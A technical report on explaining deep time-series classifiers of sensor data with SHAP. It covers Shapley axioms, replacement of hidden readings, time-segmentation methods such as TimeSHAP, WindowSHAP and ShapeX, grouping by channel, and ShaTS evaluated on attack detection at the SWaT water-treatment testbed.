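# Explaining deep time-series classifiers on multivariate sensor data with SHAP

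## Sensor windows, sequence classifiers and the Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number, which may be negative. The numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and an average prediction used as the reference. The rule for assigning them is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players should share what they earn together.

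Researchers use SHAP on deep neural networks that classify sensor recordings, for instance to find out which sensor or pump caused an alarm at a water-treatment plant. A few seconds of such a recording can hold a thousand readings, neighbouring readings are nearly identical, and several signals may track the same movement. This makes SHAP awkward to apply, because it is not obvious what should count as a "part" of the input or what removing one would mean.

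### A window from a phone

In the public dataset *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012), 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist while they walked, climbed stairs, went down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The phone measured acceleration and rotation 50 times a second. The classifier receives these readings in blocks called windows, one window per input. Each window covers 2.56 seconds, or 128 time steps, and overlaps the next by half, which gives 10,299 windows in all.

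Each window has nine channels, each of which is one measured signal. *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones Dataset*, by Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues, lists them as total acceleration, body acceleration and angular velocity, each along the x, y and z axes. The window is therefore a table of 9 rows and 128 columns, and each of its 1,152 cells is the reading of one channel at one time step.

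Six of the nine channels come from the accelerometer and three from the gyroscope, which measures rotation. The accelerometer channels cover both total acceleration and body acceleration, which is calculated by filtering out the slow part of the total (below 0.3 Hz), which the dataset's makers treat as gravity, and subtracting it. A classifier can therefore get much of the same information about a footstep from either set of acceleration channels, and this overlap makes it harder to say which set mattered.

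The dataset also includes 561 summary features for each window, such as statistics of the signal's frequencies, but the deep networks discussed here take the 1,152 readings as input. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a review of the field, describes SHAP applied to a tree-based model trained on summary features and to a deep network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers.

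### From the window to six scores

A temporal convolutional network (TCN) consists of small filters that slide along the time axis. At time step t, a first-layer filter three steps wide multiplies the readings of all nine channels at t, t−1 and t−2 by 27 learned weights and adds up the products. The same weights apply at every time step, so one filter turns the window into one new series of 128 values, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 such series, each mixing all nine channels. From the second layer on, no weight belongs to a particular sensor, so inspecting the weights will not reveal which sensor the prediction depended on.

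Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, set out the version that most people now mean by the name. Its convolutions are causal: the value at time t depends only on readings at t or earlier, and zeros pad the start of the window so that every layer keeps the same length. Its filters are also dilated, which means that they skip steps. For a single input series x, a filter f of width k with dilation d computes

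F(t) = f(0)·x(t) + f(1)·x(t − d) + … + f(k−1)·x(t − (k−1)d).

The dilation usually doubles from level to level, which lets a fairly shallow network cover a long stretch of the past. With a width of three and a dilation of four, for example, the filter combines values at t, t−4 and t−8. The span of inputs that can affect a given output is that output's receptive field. Bai and colleagues arrange the layers in residual blocks. Each block applies two dilated convolutions, each followed by a step that sets negative values to zero, and then adds its input to the result, so the block only has to learn a correction to that input.

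This network produces one vector per time step, but an activity classifier has to give one answer for the whole window, so its designer must add a read-out. One option is to keep only the vector at the last time step, which in a causal network is the only one that can draw on the entire window. Another is to average the vectors over time. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, uses averaging on this same dataset, in an ordinary one-dimensional convolutional network with three convolutional blocks before the average and a final linear layer after it with one output per activity. In a causal network, the choice of read-out affects how much different moments can influence the answer. With averaging, a reading from early in the window enters many of the averaged vectors, while a reading from the last time step enters only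 one.

Other architectures compute the scores from the window differently. A recurrent network, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), goes through the time steps in order and updates a hidden state that summarizes the earlier steps. Pebrianto's version runs in both directions, then averages over time with learned weights. A transformer compares positions directly. *PE-TSFM* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts each channel of a power converter's sensor data into short patches and compares the patches first across time and then across channels. Removing the comparison across channels lowered accuracy by roughly 30%. The definition of the Shapley value doesn't depend on the architecture. It requires only a function f that takes a complete window and returns a number, though the architecture does matter for computing the values quickly.

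### Which number to explain

The final layer returns six unbounded numbers, called logits, one per activity. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all six exponentials. The user chooses which activity to explain and whether to explain its logit or its probability. The activity is normally the one the classifier predicted, but a user who wonders why the network did not choose "sitting" can explain the output for "sitting" instead.

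Attributions on the probability scale are easy to read but are compressed near 0 and 1. The log-odds of a class with probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. A 0.09 rise in probability adds about 0.4 to the log-odds when it starts from 0.50 and about 2.4 when it starts from 0.90. Many deep classifiers are confident on most windows, so the two scales can give noticeably different attributions for the same prediction.

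The raw logit is a third candidate, and with more than two classes it differs from the log-odds. If a reading raises all six logits equally, the probabilities do not change, but an explanation of the "walking" logit will still attribute the increase in that logit to the reading. Below, f is the output for one chosen activity on one chosen scale.

### Shapley's rule

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a function v that gives the value of every coalition, that is, of every subset of the players. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, asked what a player could expect to gain from taking part in such a game. His answer for player i is

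φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution, the amount by which the value rises when i joins S. The first is a weight. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S have arrived when i does. With three players, the empty coalition gets weight 1/3, each of the two one-player coalitions 1/6, and the coalition of both other players 1/3. So φ(i) is what player i adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders.

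Shapley derived the formula from axioms and showed that no other rule satisfies them. He used three. In the modern notation of Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, the first of these says that if players outside some group never affect any coalition's value, the members of the group share everything. Later authors usually split that axiom in two, which gives the familiar list of four:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
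- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** a player who never changes any coalition's value receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

The Shapley value is linear, so if a classifier averages the outputs of five networks, its attributions are the average of the five networks' attributions, provided that the players and the method of hiding readings stay the same.

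Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions of any classifier. The players were the values of the input features, and the amount divided among them was the difference between the prediction and the expected prediction when no feature is known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the approach SHAP. They observed that six existing explanation methods approximate a prediction by a constant plus one term per feature, and proved that among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values satisfy three requirements. Local accuracy, which corresponds to efficiency, requires the constant and the terms to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires the term for an absent feature to be zero. Consistency requires that a feature's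 attribution not decrease if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

### The value of a coalition of readings

A classifier f does not by itself define the game v that the Shapley value requires, because f accepts only complete windows and has no output for a window in which the gyroscope is "absent". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that someone has to choose how to construct v from f, since the axioms do not specify it.

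The usual construction borrows readings from other windows. Let x be the window to explain, and let b₁ to b_K be K background windows, for instance a sample from the training data. To evaluate a coalition S, keep the readings of x that belong to players in S, fill every other cell with the reading from the same cell of a background window, run the classifier, and repeat for all K background windows:

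v(S) = (1/K) Σₖ f(visible readings of x, hidden readings of bₖ).

The value v is f(x) when every player is visible and the classifier's average output on the background windows when none is. By efficiency, the attributions sum to f(x) minus that average. By linearity, they are also the average of K sets of attributions, each comparing x with a single background window.

Hiding the gyroscope in the phone window, for example, means overwriting 3 × 128 = 384 cells and leaving the other 768 unchanged. The resulting artificial window combines acceleration from one person's walk with rotation perhaps recorded while another person was lying down. If total and body acceleration are separate players, then in some artificial windows total minus body acceleration will no longer equal any plausible gravity signal. The classifier still scores these artificial windows, and the attributions depend on those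 scores.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead averaged over all possible values of the hidden features, with equal weight. Lundberg and Lee first defined v(S) as the expected output given the visible readings, which requires filling the gaps with values that are likely to occur alongside those readings. They then assumed that the features are independent, which reduces the definition to the background average above. If the model is also linear, a single average input is enough. Neither assumption holds for a deep network applied to accelerometer data, because neighbouring readings depend on each other and the network is nonlinear.

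### A game with two players

Suppose the accelerometer, with its six channels, is one player and the gyroscope is the other, and f is the probability of "walking upstairs". The coalition values are 0.2 with neither sensor visible, 0.5 with the accelerometer alone, 0.3 with the gyroscope alone, and 0.9 with both. The players can arrive in two orders.

| Order | Accelerometer adds | Gyroscope adds |
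|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Gyroscope first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values sum to 0.7, which is 0.9 − 0.2, as efficiency requires.

Revealing the accelerometer alone would raise the probability by 0.3, and hiding it when both sensors are visible would lower the probability by 0.6. Its Shapley value, 0.45, is the average of these two amounts and is easy to misread as one of them. The same figures can be reached by separating out the sensors' joint effect. Alone, the sensors add 0.3 and 0.1, but together they add 0.7, and the Shapley value gives each sensor half of the extra 0.3. A reader can't detect this joint effect from the two final values.

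Sensors can also duplicate each other, and the averaging helps in this case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either input is hidden, the answer is still certain to be 1, so a method that hides one input at a time assigns no importance to either. Their version of the game starts from the expected answer with both inputs hidden, which is 3/4, since three of the four possible pairs give 1. Revealing either input raises this to 1, and revealing the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each input receives 1/8. Total and body acceleration could easily behave this way in the phone window. The network may still predict well when one is hidden, even if hiding both would ruin the prediction.

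### What each application has to choose

Once the output to explain is fixed, applying SHAP to a sensor window requires three more choices: which parts of the window are the players, what replaces hidden readings, and which estimator computes the Shapley values.

The players can be the 1,152 cells, the nine channels, the two sensors, or segments (runs of consecutive time steps treated as one unit). *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) presents a Shapley-based method for explaining the output of models that detect anomalies in industrial plants. The method groups features by time step, sensor or industrial process before computing any Shapley values. Many of the earlier systems that the paper reviews assigned values to individual features and added them up by sensor afterwards.

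The background average is one way to replace hidden readings. It is called marginal replacement because it ignores the visible readings, while conditional replacement takes them into account. The simplest alternative is a single fixed value, such as zero or the channel's mean. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that the choice of replacement can significantly change both the attributions and what they mean.

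Exact Shapley values require evaluating every coalition of players, so the choice of estimator depends on the number of players. Two players have only four coalitions. Nine channels have 512, which with 100 background windows means about 51,000 runs of the classifier, still feasible for a small network. With 1,152 cells, the number of coalitions has 347 digits, too many to evaluate. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead sampled the orders in which players join a coalition. Lundberg and Lee proposed both a regression on coalitions and a shortcut that passes contributions backwards through a network's layers.

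Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they estimate the Shapley values. Two studies that use different estimators may be approximating the same quantity, one more accurately than the other, but if they use different players or replacements, they are computing different quantities, even if both call them SHAP values. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 methods, many of which do not use the Shapley value, and classifies them by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Hiding one feature at a time, the procedure that failed on "1 OR 1", differs from SHAP in how it summarises each feature's influence.

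The axioms guarantee a particular division of v, but not that v, which is built from artificial windows, captures what the classifier relies on when it receives real ones. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the classifier uses. A common check is the deletion test, which replaces readings in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the prediction changes. Such checks are still less common than the attributions themselves, and *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) describes the quantitative evaluation of faithfulness in activity recognition as limited.

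## Grouping time steps into segments

If each time step of the phone window is a player, hiding one player overwrites nine readings, and the 128 players form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ coalitions. Cutting the window into eight segments of 16 steps reduces this to 256 coalitions. With 100 background windows, computing the Shapley values exactly then takes 25,600 runs of the classifier, which is feasible.

Single time steps would make poor players even if computing time were not a constraint. Suppose ten neighbouring steps with almost the same readings record one foot strike, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability of "walking" by 0.3. As with "1 OR 1", hiding only one step changes nothing, and the ten steps share the credit equally, at 0.03 each. *WindowSHAP*, by Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, describes this effect in hospital records, where strongly dependent readings split their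 joint contribution into many small values that are hard to interpret. Small values are also hard to estimate, since a sampling error of 0.01 is a third of 0.03 but only a thirtieth of 0.3.

Coalitions of single steps also produce unnatural windows. If 64 of the 128 steps are visible, chosen at random, the artificial window switches between the real recording and the background 64 times on average. With four of eight segments visible, the average is four. Convolutional filters respond to these jumps, which occur throughout the window when single steps are used.

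A segment's value is generally not the sum of the values its steps would receive separately. Suppose the same jolt appears in steps a and b, c is a later step, and the output rises by 0.6 only if c and at least one of a and b are visible. If each step is a separate player, a and b get 0.1 each and c gets 0.4. If a and b form one segment, the segment gets 0.3 and c gets 0.3. Both divisions satisfy Shapley's axioms, so the meaning of an explanation depends partly on the choice of segments.

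### TimeSHAP: merging the distant past

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers from sequences of events, such as logins and transactions. In a sample of 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, the median length was 138.5 events and the longest was 2,187. The budget of 32,000 sampled coalitions covered about 10⁻³⁶ percent of those possible for a sequence of median length.

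The algorithm keeps recent events as separate players and merges all older events into one. To find the cut, it starts at the end of the sequence and moves back one event at a time. At each position, it treats the events before the cut as one player and those after it as another, so computing their Shapley values exactly takes only four coalitions. It stops when the absolute Shapley value of the older part falls below a chosen tolerance. Merging i events divides the number of coalitions by 2^(i−1), while the computation needed for the search grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

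A tolerance of 0.025 cut the median number of players from 138.5 to 14. With 32,000 coalitions, exact computation is possible up to about 15 players, so it became feasible for 58.3% of the sequences, up from 10.0%. Over ten runs, the ratio of the values' standard deviation to their mean fell from 1.71 to 0.98, but the values still varied between runs by about as much as their average size.

TimeSHAP can also attribute the output to single cells. It first finds the most important events and features, and treats each cell where they intersect as a separate player. The remaining cells of each important event form one player, as do those of each important feature. The merged past is another player, and all other cells form the last one. In the paper's illustration, which has 60 events and 10 features, selecting two important events and three important features reduces 600 cells to 13 players.

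The pruning suits a task in which the network judges the latest event. In a window cut from a steady walk, however, a foot strike at time step 20 is as good evidence as one at time step 110. Nayebi and colleagues therefore object to the assumption that later time steps matter more, and suspect that it explains TimeSHAP's weaker results on two of their three datasets. The stopping rule is also weak because it depends on the net value of the older part. If an early burst of movement adds 0.2 and a pause after it subtracts 0.2, both can be merged into one player with a value near zero.

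Later researchers have still built on the method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to irregular intensive-care records and to a network that predicts at every time step. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023), a survey, describes the method as one of two techniques that make KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression on coalitions, computationally practical for longer series.

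### WindowSHAP: fixed, sliding and dynamic windows

WindowSHAP, published in 2023, drops the assumption about the past. Its "windows" are what this report calls segments. Nayebi and colleagues offer three versions of the method.

The stationary version cuts the time axis into segments of equal length, except perhaps the last. Each segment of each channel is a player, so dividing the nine-channel phone window into eight segments gives 72 players. That is far too many to compute exact Shapley values, so Nayebi and colleagues still estimate them from a sample of coalitions.

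In the sliding version, a segment moves along the series by a fixed stride. At every position, each channel has two players, the part inside the segment and the part outside it. A step's value is the average value of all segments that contained it, divided by the segment length. Nayebi and colleagues added this version because fixed segments may explain steps near a boundary poorly. Each position is a separate game, so the final values need not sum to the difference between the output and the background output.

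The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one segment. It computes each segment's Shapley value, halves every segment whose value exceeds a threshold, and repeats until no segment exceeds the threshold or the number of segments reaches a limit. Important parts of the series therefore end up in shorter segments than the rest. For one intensive-care patient, it split the heart-rate record in half. The earlier half counted towards survival, and the later half, when the pulse was faster, counted towards death. As in TimeSHAP, opposite effects within a segment can cancel, and the algorithm then never splits that segment.

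Nayebi and colleagues tested the three versions of WindowSHAP on recurrent networks trained on clinical data, using 50 test samples from each of three datasets. They altered the readings with the highest attributions and measured how much the network's loss rose. WindowSHAP matched or beat KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP in nearly every comparison, and on one brain-injury monitoring dataset it raised the loss more than twice as much. On the hospital records of brain-injury patients it was not significantly better than TimeSHAP, and KernelSHAP did slightly better in one of the two tests on general intensive-care data. The time saving is clearer. With 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, merging ten steps at a time cut processor time by 80%.

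The versions need tuning, and a single threshold doesn't suit every prediction because the values being split depend on the size of the output. This may be why the dynamic version has since performed unevenly. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) tested the versions on synthetic signals with a known answer. The cosine similarity to that answer was 0.909 for the sliding version, 0.802 for the stationary and 0.534 for the dynamic.

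### ShapeX: segments that follow learned shapes

Unlike the methods above, *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) places boundaries according to the shape of the signal. It does this with shapelets, short patterns that help to tell the classes apart. Before explaining any predictions, it trains a separate model to learn a small set of shapelets from labelled series. The training rewards shapelets that predict the class, resemble some stretch of the data, and differ from one another.

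To explain a new series, ShapeX slides each shapelet along it and scores the match at every step. The steps where a shapelet's score exceeds a threshold form a segment, and the segments are the players. To hide a segment that runs from step s to step e, ShapeX draws a straight line between the readings at its two ends:

b(t) = x(s) + (t − s)/(e − s) × (x(e) − x(s)).

If the reading is 1.0 at step 40 and 1.4 at step 60, linear interpolation sets step 50 to 1.2. This avoids the abrupt jumps that filling with zeros often creates at the segment's boundaries. It also preserves any steady trend across the segment, so removing the segment hardly changes the output of a classifier that relies on that trend.

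ShapeX saves time by considering only coalitions of segments that are directly or indirectly connected to the segment being scored. According to Huang and colleagues, the computation per segment is proportional to the number of segments. Because ShapeX leaves out some coalitions, its results may not equal the Shapley values of the full game or sum to the output difference.

On heartbeat recordings in which labels mark the decisive part of each beat, ShapeX scored 0.72 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect match. The next best method scored 0.66. Huang and colleagues then removed ShapeX's components one at a time. Replacing the straight line with zeros lowered the precision-recall score only slightly, from 0.7225 to 0.7085. Using the raw match scores as the explanation, without forming segments, lowered the recall score from 0.70 to 0.38. Weakening the training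 of the shapelets caused the largest drops, with the precision-recall score falling to 0.24 when the shapelets were not required to resemble the data.

ShapeX also had the best average result across 112 public datasets, but that comparison did not include TimeSHAP or WindowSHAP. The evidence that learned segments beat equal ones is therefore limited to a comparison on two datasets, in which equal segments did worse. ShapeX handles only one channel, and users must choose the threshold and the number and length of the shapelets.

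### Eight segmentation methods compared

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared segmentation methods while keeping the estimator the same.

| Method | Where it puts the boundaries |
|---|---|
| Equal length | At regular intervals |
| ClaSP | Where a classifier can best tell the subsequences on the left from those on the right |
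| Information gain | Where a split most reduces the entropy of the series |
| Greedy Gaussian | Where the series best divides into stretches that each follow a Gaussian distribution |
| NNSegment | Where adjacent short stretches have different nearest neighbours |
| Binary segmentation | At the strongest change point, then at the strongest within each half |
| Bottom-up | Wherever boundaries remain after merging many short segments |
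| Kernel change-point detection | Where the mean shifts after a kernel transformation |

Two of the five datasets, GunPoint (hand position, 150 steps) and brightness curves of stars from the Kepler space telescope (4,767 steps), have a single channel. The others are UWave (three accelerometer channels, 315 steps), recordings of eye movement (two channels, 1,250 steps) and MilitaryPress (eight channels of body position during a weightlifting exercise, 161 steps). Of the four classifiers, only ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections, is deep. MiniRocket feeds the outputs of many fixed convolutions to a linear model, QUANT feeds quantiles of intervals to an ensemble of trees, and the fourth is a random forest. Two scores, InterpretTime and AUC Difference, measured the quality of the explanations by replacing readings in order of attributed importance.

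For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the segmentation method made almost no difference. Equal segments, which require no computation to find, usually did as well as the alternatives or better. One reason is that the other methods often produced nearly equal segments. Papadeas and colleagues checked this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all segments have the same length and falls as the lengths diverge. On the usual definition, four segments of 32 steps score 1, while one of 116 steps and three of 4 steps score 0.30. Some methods departed far from equal lengths, but only on the Kepler curves, so the study is a weaker test of uneven segments than one would expect from the number of methods.

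Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method. This is plausible because the number determines how precisely an explanation can locate anything in time, but none of their published charts plots a score against the number of segments. The finding that the method seldom matters has much more direct support.

ResNet on the Kepler curves was the clearest exception. Binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation cut these curves into a few very long pieces and some very short ones. When InterpretTime replaced readings with random noise and the explanation used a background of zeros, these three methods did worse than the rest. When it replaced readings with the overall mean, they did better, especially with an average background. Most of the methods had similar AUC Difference scores. These results are a poor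 basis for choosing a segmentation, because which methods did better depended on the replacement used in the test.

The study also compared a background of zeros, the default in the widely used explanation library Captum, with the average of the training series. The two usually performed alike. With MiniRocket on GunPoint and MilitaryPress, the average background scored better on AUC Difference under every segmentation. On InterpretTime, zeros scored better for GunPoint, and the better background for MilitaryPress depended on the replacement. Papadeas and colleagues traced the GunPoint disagreement to the InterpretTime score, which assumes that accuracy falls steadily as more of the series is corrupted. In the example they examined, the classifier's accuracy dipped and then recovered. They recommend the average background. In preliminary runs, a sample of several training series did slightly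 better but took much more computation.

Kim and Park (2026) give a partial counterexample from forecasting in *GroupSegment-SHAP*. On data from an electricity transformer, change-point segments did better on their deletion score than the same number of equal segments when related channels formed joint players (25.86 against 23.25), but worse when each channel was its own player (18.15 against 20.79). The results of Huang and colleagues are also compatible with the 2025 comparison, because shapelets are trained on the class labels, whereas the eight methods detect changes in the signal whether or not they matter to the class. For a new sensor problem, equal segments are the sensible default, and a more elaborate method is worth using only if it outperforms them on the user's own data.

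### From segments back to time steps

Heat maps and deletion tests need a number for every step, so a segment's value has to be spread over its steps. Copying the value to each step is simplest but misleading when segment lengths differ. If a 10-step segment has a value of 0.2 and a 50-step segment has a value of 0.3, copying makes each step of the longer segment look more important, and the step values sum to 17 instead of 0.5. Dividing each value by the segment's length corrects the sum, but it gives 0.02 per step in the short segment and 0.006 in the long one, which reverses the order.

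Both rankings are informative because the longer segment contributed more to the prediction, while the shorter one contributed more per reading. A deletion test with a budget of ten steps should start with the shorter segment. If the values were spread evenly within each segment, removing the shorter one would take away 0.2, compared with 0.06 for ten steps of the longer one.

Papadeas and colleagues present dividing by segment length as a new technique, although WindowSHAP had used the same formula two years earlier. Their contribution was to measure its effect. It improved the scores in the vast majority of cases, with the largest gains on the eye-movement and Kepler data, where segment lengths varied most. When segments were equal in length, it changed almost nothing, because dividing every value by the same number preserves their order.

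Dividing a segment's Shapley value by its length assumes that every time step in the segment matters equally, which the value alone can't establish. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead distributes the value in proportion to an occlusion profile, which records how the output changes when parts of the segment are hidden. In a recording of a heartbeat, this concentrates the value on the sharp central peak without changing the total. However, the division within the segment comes from the occlusion profile, so it does not carry the guarantees of the Shapley value.

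### When a boundary cuts an event

Equal-length segments have boundaries set without regard to the signal, so they can split an event. Suppose a foot strike lasts 12 steps and raises the output by 0.4. If it falls inside one 16-step segment, that segment receives 0.4, or 0.025 per step. If a boundary cuts the strike in half and the output rises only when the whole strike is present, each of the two segments receives 0.2, or 0.0125 per step. The peak on the heat map is then half as high and twice as wide, and an unrelated segment worth 0.3 ranks above both halves of the strike, even though the strike as a whole contributes more.

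The split also hides how the network uses the event. Each half would receive the same 0.2 if either half alone were enough to raise the output by 0.4. Coalitions that contain only one half also have an artificial edge in the middle of the strike, and the network may respond to that edge.

Sliding segments make split events less of a problem, because an event split at one position is whole at another. However, Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that averaging across positions spreads value from relevant time steps onto irrelevant ones nearby. A simple check with equal segments is to shift all the boundaries by half a segment and compute the values again. If the ranking changes, it depended on where the boundaries were.

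If experts already have names for the parts of a signal, those parts can serve as segments. Menadjiev and colleagues use the standard waves of a heartbeat because, they argue, a cardiologist can do little with the information that "sample 137 was important". When no such names exist, their software proposes regions. If a boundary would split a meaningful region, the software moves it to the nearest clean break.

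With several channels, there may be no boundary that suits all of them. A boundary that suits the vertical acceleration can split a rotation that the gyroscope is still recording. ClaSP and NNSegment avoid this by segmenting each channel separately. This keeps the events whole, but it gives each channel its own set of players and so multiplies the number of coalitions.

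## Grouping channels, alone and together with time

An operator investigating an alarm wants to know which valve or sensor to check, so the explanation needs one number per device. One way is to compute a Shapley value for every cell and add up the values of each device's cells. Another is to treat each device as a single player, so that its readings are either all visible or all hidden. The two methods generally give different numbers, even when every Shapley value is exact.

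### Why a sensor's value is not the sum of its cells

Suppose sensor A supplies cells a and b, sensor B supplies cell c, and the output is 1 if all three cells are visible and 0 otherwise. If the cells are the players, the last one to arrive adds 1, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/3. Sensor A's total is then 2/3 and sensor B's is 1/3. If the sensors are the players, the same reasoning gives each sensor 1/2. Both divisions sum to 1, so the efficiency axiom doesn't favor either.

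The general rule comes from breaking the game into interactions. The interaction d(T) of a set of cells T is the part of v(T) that its smaller subsets do not account for:

d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(R),

where the sum runs over all subsets R of T except T itself. The value of any coalition is then the sum of the interactions it contains, and the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the players involved. With cells as players, a sensor that supplies k of the |T| cells in an interaction receives k/|T| of it. With sensors as players, each of the g sensors that the interaction touches receives 1/g, however many cells it supplies.

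Both procedures assign an interaction within one sensor entirely to that sensor, and they split an interaction between two cells of different sensors equally between those sensors. They can therefore disagree only on interactions among three or more cells, as in the example above.

Summing can also give the sensor with more cells a smaller share. In the earlier example of a jolt recorded in both a and b, where the network needed c and either of them, a and b received 0.2 in total as separate players but 0.3 as one. The pairs {a, c} and {b, c} each have an interaction of 0.6, and the three cells together have one of −0.6, which corrects for counting the same 0.6 twice. Two-thirds of that correction is assigned to a and b when they are separate players, but only half when they are one. So summing overstates a sensor's share when the network needs both of its readings and understates it when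 either is enough. Sensor windows contain many cases of both kinds, so the direction of the difference is hard to predict.

A sensor's number of cells can also affect its summed share for reasons unrelated to the signal, such as sampling rate. In the phone window, the accelerometer has 768 cells and the gyroscope has 384. If an interaction needs every cell, the accelerometer gets 2/3 of the credit when its cells' SHAP values are summed, and 1/2 when each sensor is treated as a single player. If the accelerometer recorded twice as often and the network still needed every cell, its summed share would rise to 4/5, while its share as a player would stay at 1/2.

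In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) call the sums "post-grouped" values. They see no reason to prefer them, because the sums are not always the groups' Shapley values and take longer to compute. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proves that, for a given set of groups, the group Shapley value is the only value that satisfies the four Shapley axioms.

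The user still has to choose the groups, and the attributions depend on that choice. If total acceleration, body acceleration and rotation are three players and the network needs all of them, each gets 1/3, so the two accelerometer players together are back to 2/3. The best choice is usually the unit the user's question is about. Someone deciding whether to leave the gyroscope out of the next device should make the gyroscope a player.

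Jullum and colleagues also prove that the two procedures give the same result if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. The proof requires independence because it uses conditional replacement, where a visible reading in one group can change the values filled in for another. With marginal replacement, the additive form is enough. A TCN is unlikely to have that form, since its first layer mixes all the channels.

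In their simulations with linear regression models, products of two features from different groups did not make the two procedures give different results, as the rule predicts, but stronger correlation between the groups did. For a nonlinear model with pairwise interactions, the results differed greatly even when the features were independent. Exact values could not produce that gap, so it probably comes from how the simulation was computed.

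### ShaTS on a water-treatment testbed

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by practical meaning or by statistical dependence. ShaTS groups them by practical meaning. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested it on recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small but fully working treatment plant with six processes, from raw-water storage to distribution. The recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators, sampled once a second for 11 days, and include 36 cyberattacks that physically affected the plant.

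Seven devices never changed state, which left 44. The researchers turned the states of valves and pumps into binary columns, so some devices supplied several. The classifier, a bidirectional LSTM, received 69 features over ten seconds, or 690 cells, and returned the probability of an attack. It detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data.

ShaTS groups these cells in three ways:

- **By time:** ten players, each with all the readings from one second.
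- **By device:** 44 players, each with everything one sensor or actuator recorded in the window.
- **By process:** six players, each with all the devices in one stage of treatment.

For comparison, the researchers ran KernelSHAP on the 690 cells and then added up the values. Both methods used the same 500 background windows, about 12% of which came from attacks.

Grouping by time gave a plausible picture of how attacks begin and end. As successive windows moved past the end of one attack, the attribution shifted towards the start of the window, until only the earliest second contributed noticeably. The summed KernelSHAP values showed this much less clearly. But the evidence is visual, and only nine detected attacks began or ended within the test data.

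With the other two groupings, the researchers could count the attacks in which the player with the largest share of the total attribution had been attacked. For each attack, they averaged every player's share over all the attack's windows.

| Largest share belongs to | Grouped beforehand (ShaTS) | Summed afterwards (KernelSHAP) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacked device | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| An attacked process | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

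The device counts are slightly higher than the paper's own list of attacks supports. In that list, the top-ranked device is among those attacked in 13 cases for ShaTS and five for KernelSHAP. The process counts match the list. Six of the attacks involved two processes, so choosing a process at random would succeed 4.5 times on average. KernelSHAP succeeded eight times, which is not much better.

The gap was widest in the attack on sensor AIT504. ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the attribution, while KernelSHAP gave it 17.8%, just behind another sensor with 17.9%.

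### Finding the target and explaining the detector

These counts compare an explanation with the attackers' target, so they don't measure faithfulness, which depends on what the detector used. In one attack on a valve that feeds the raw-water tank, ShaTS ranked the tank's level sensor first. This counted as a miss, even though the explanation was faithful if the detector recognised the attack from the water level.

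In two attacks on pump P101 and other devices, both methods ranked another pump, P102, first, and ShaTS gave it 88.0% and 91.6% of the attribution. Since two different estimators agreed on a device that nobody had attacked, the most likely explanation is that the detector relied on P102. In another case, the attacked valve was not among the detector's inputs, so no explanation could have named it.

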